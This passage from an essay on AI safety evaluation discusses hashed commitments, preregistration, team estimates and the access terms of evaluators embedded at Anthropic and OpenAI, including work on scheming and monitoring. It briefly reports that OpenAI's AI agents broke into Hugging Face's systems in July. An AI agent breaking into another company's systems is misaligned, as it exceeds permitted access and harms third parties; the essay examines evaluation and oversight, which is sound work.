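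If the engineer's file contained only "30%", an outsider could hash every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The engineer should therefore add a long random string to the file and keep the string private until the release. An author could also publish hashes of three different forecasts and later release only the one that came true. A public, numbered list of hashes, each with a date for releasing its document, would show that the other two had not been released.

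Hashes could also help with redaction. METR could publish a hash of each page of its 100-page report on Anthropic, using a different random string for each page. If Anthropic later agreed to publish a single page, or a parliamentary committee received a full copy, readers could confirm that METR had written that text in October. The hashes would not show that the text was correct or force anyone to release it.

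The International Network asks testers to log a "code commit hash", which identifies the version of the testing program so that others can run the same one. For commitments made in advance, the network recommends preregistration, which in AI testing means writing, reviewing and approving the planned experiments and a draft report before work on the model begins. If the plan contains nothing secret, publishing it is better than publishing only its hash, because critics can then object before the test.

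### A second team

Two teams studied the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants, but only METR assessed Anthropic's acceleration from the inside. A second assessment would be expensive and would require Anthropic to open its records again.

A single team can do a version of this with less work. Each member reads the evidence, writes down an estimate and publishes a hash of it before anyone discusses the results. The team then releases the individual estimates with its conclusion. If five people had put Anthropic's acceleration at 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.8, readers would learn much more than they do from "around twice", and competitors would learn nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. The spread would probably be too narrow, because people who work together share assumptions, but it would be better than reporting no spread at all.

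OpenAI now has several outside assessors, but they will not provide a repeat of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with four organizations. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Apollo and METR will both look at monitoring, but otherwise only one team will study each question.

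### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can do things outsiders can't, such as rerun tests on unreleased models and ask staff why they made a choice. How much the public learns depends on the terms of the arrangement. When Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026, it acknowledged that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

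Anthropic's agreement with METR followed on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels, and evaluators on the lowest need its approval to publish anything.

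In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but the terms of November 16 fall short of that. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI and write two reports.

| Assessor | What the company can keep out of a report | What the assessor can do about it |
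|---|---|---|
| METR, inside Anthropic | Passages in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto | Dispute a redaction in public without revealing the text |
| SecureBio, on Anthropic's lowest level of access | Anything, since publication needs approval | Ask for approval |
| Apollo, inside OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable | Explain how the redactions affect its conclusions |

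METR's current terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those for its November report, when the company could remove anything that was not public. But the current terms might not have changed that report much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot share publicly, and much of the evidence on why progress has sped up is probably of that kind.

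Apollo may also publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but judgments are often not written down, so Apollo may have no other way to establish them. In its May review, METR corrected Anthropic's survey result because Anthropic had told it about one respondent's unclear reply. If an OpenAI employee told Apollo something similar, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm it.

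OpenAI also decides whom the assessors can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that they can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that, by OpenAI's own account, METR's work there will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

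Messages sent while a judgment was being made may be more useful for tracing it than later interviews. Someone interviewed in November about a July decision gives the reason as they see it in November, while messages from July record what people were saying when they decided.

Both companies choose their own assessors. Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up this kind of evaluation. These interests don't make Accenture's findings wrong, but they belong in the audit card's section on selection and payment, which 17 of the 20 reports in the survey had left blank.

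Embedded evaluators also need to record their own judgments. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, with six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which, they wrote, have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' reports as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. When an AI agent decides which of thousands of logs to examine, the record should name the agent and its version, and a person should redo a sample of its choices.

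One of Anthropic's rules could make a real repeat easier. Clubic reports that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see the work of the six METR employees. If some of those colleagues received the same evidence, they could reach a second conclusion without knowing the first, although both groups would have learned their methods at the same organization. METR has also designed an assessment that it can repeat periodically, the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies' best internal models.

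### Time and secrecy

Writing all this down takes time that testers often don't have. Staufer and colleagues concede that audit cards would be a burden, especially for small organizations and urgent tests, and some of the experts they interviewed blamed missing details on lack of time. A tester with two weeks of access to a model has to choose between running another experiment and taking better notes. Better notes are usually more valuable for the few judgments that decide the verdict, because a later team can run another experiment but can't recover the reasons for a judgment once the testers have forgotten them.

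Large logs are feasible when the evidence is public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria and published all 780 scores, each with the supporting passage and reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the scoring is subjective, but a reader who disagrees with a score can check the passage and substitute their own score. Readers can't do this for a verdict on an unreleased model if the supporting evidence is secret.

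However, a whole entry rarely has to be secret. Barnett and Thiergart would publish a developer's assumptions only where that is safe, since a list of possible attacks could give attackers ideas. The sensitive parts are usually the evidence and the reason, and METR's four criteria for judging redactions suit them well. The name, the date and the size of an adjustment seldom help an attacker or a competitor.

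Suppose the port's inspection report is confidential because it shows where the harbor is weakest. The port can still publish that its engineer raised the forecast from 20% to 30% on March 3 by counting four more years, along with a hash of the full entry. An outsider can then repeat the arithmetic and see that counting only two of the four years would give 25%. If the port releases the entry years later, the outsider can use the hash to check that nobody rewrote the reason. Until then, only someone who has seen the inspection report can judge whether four years was the right number.
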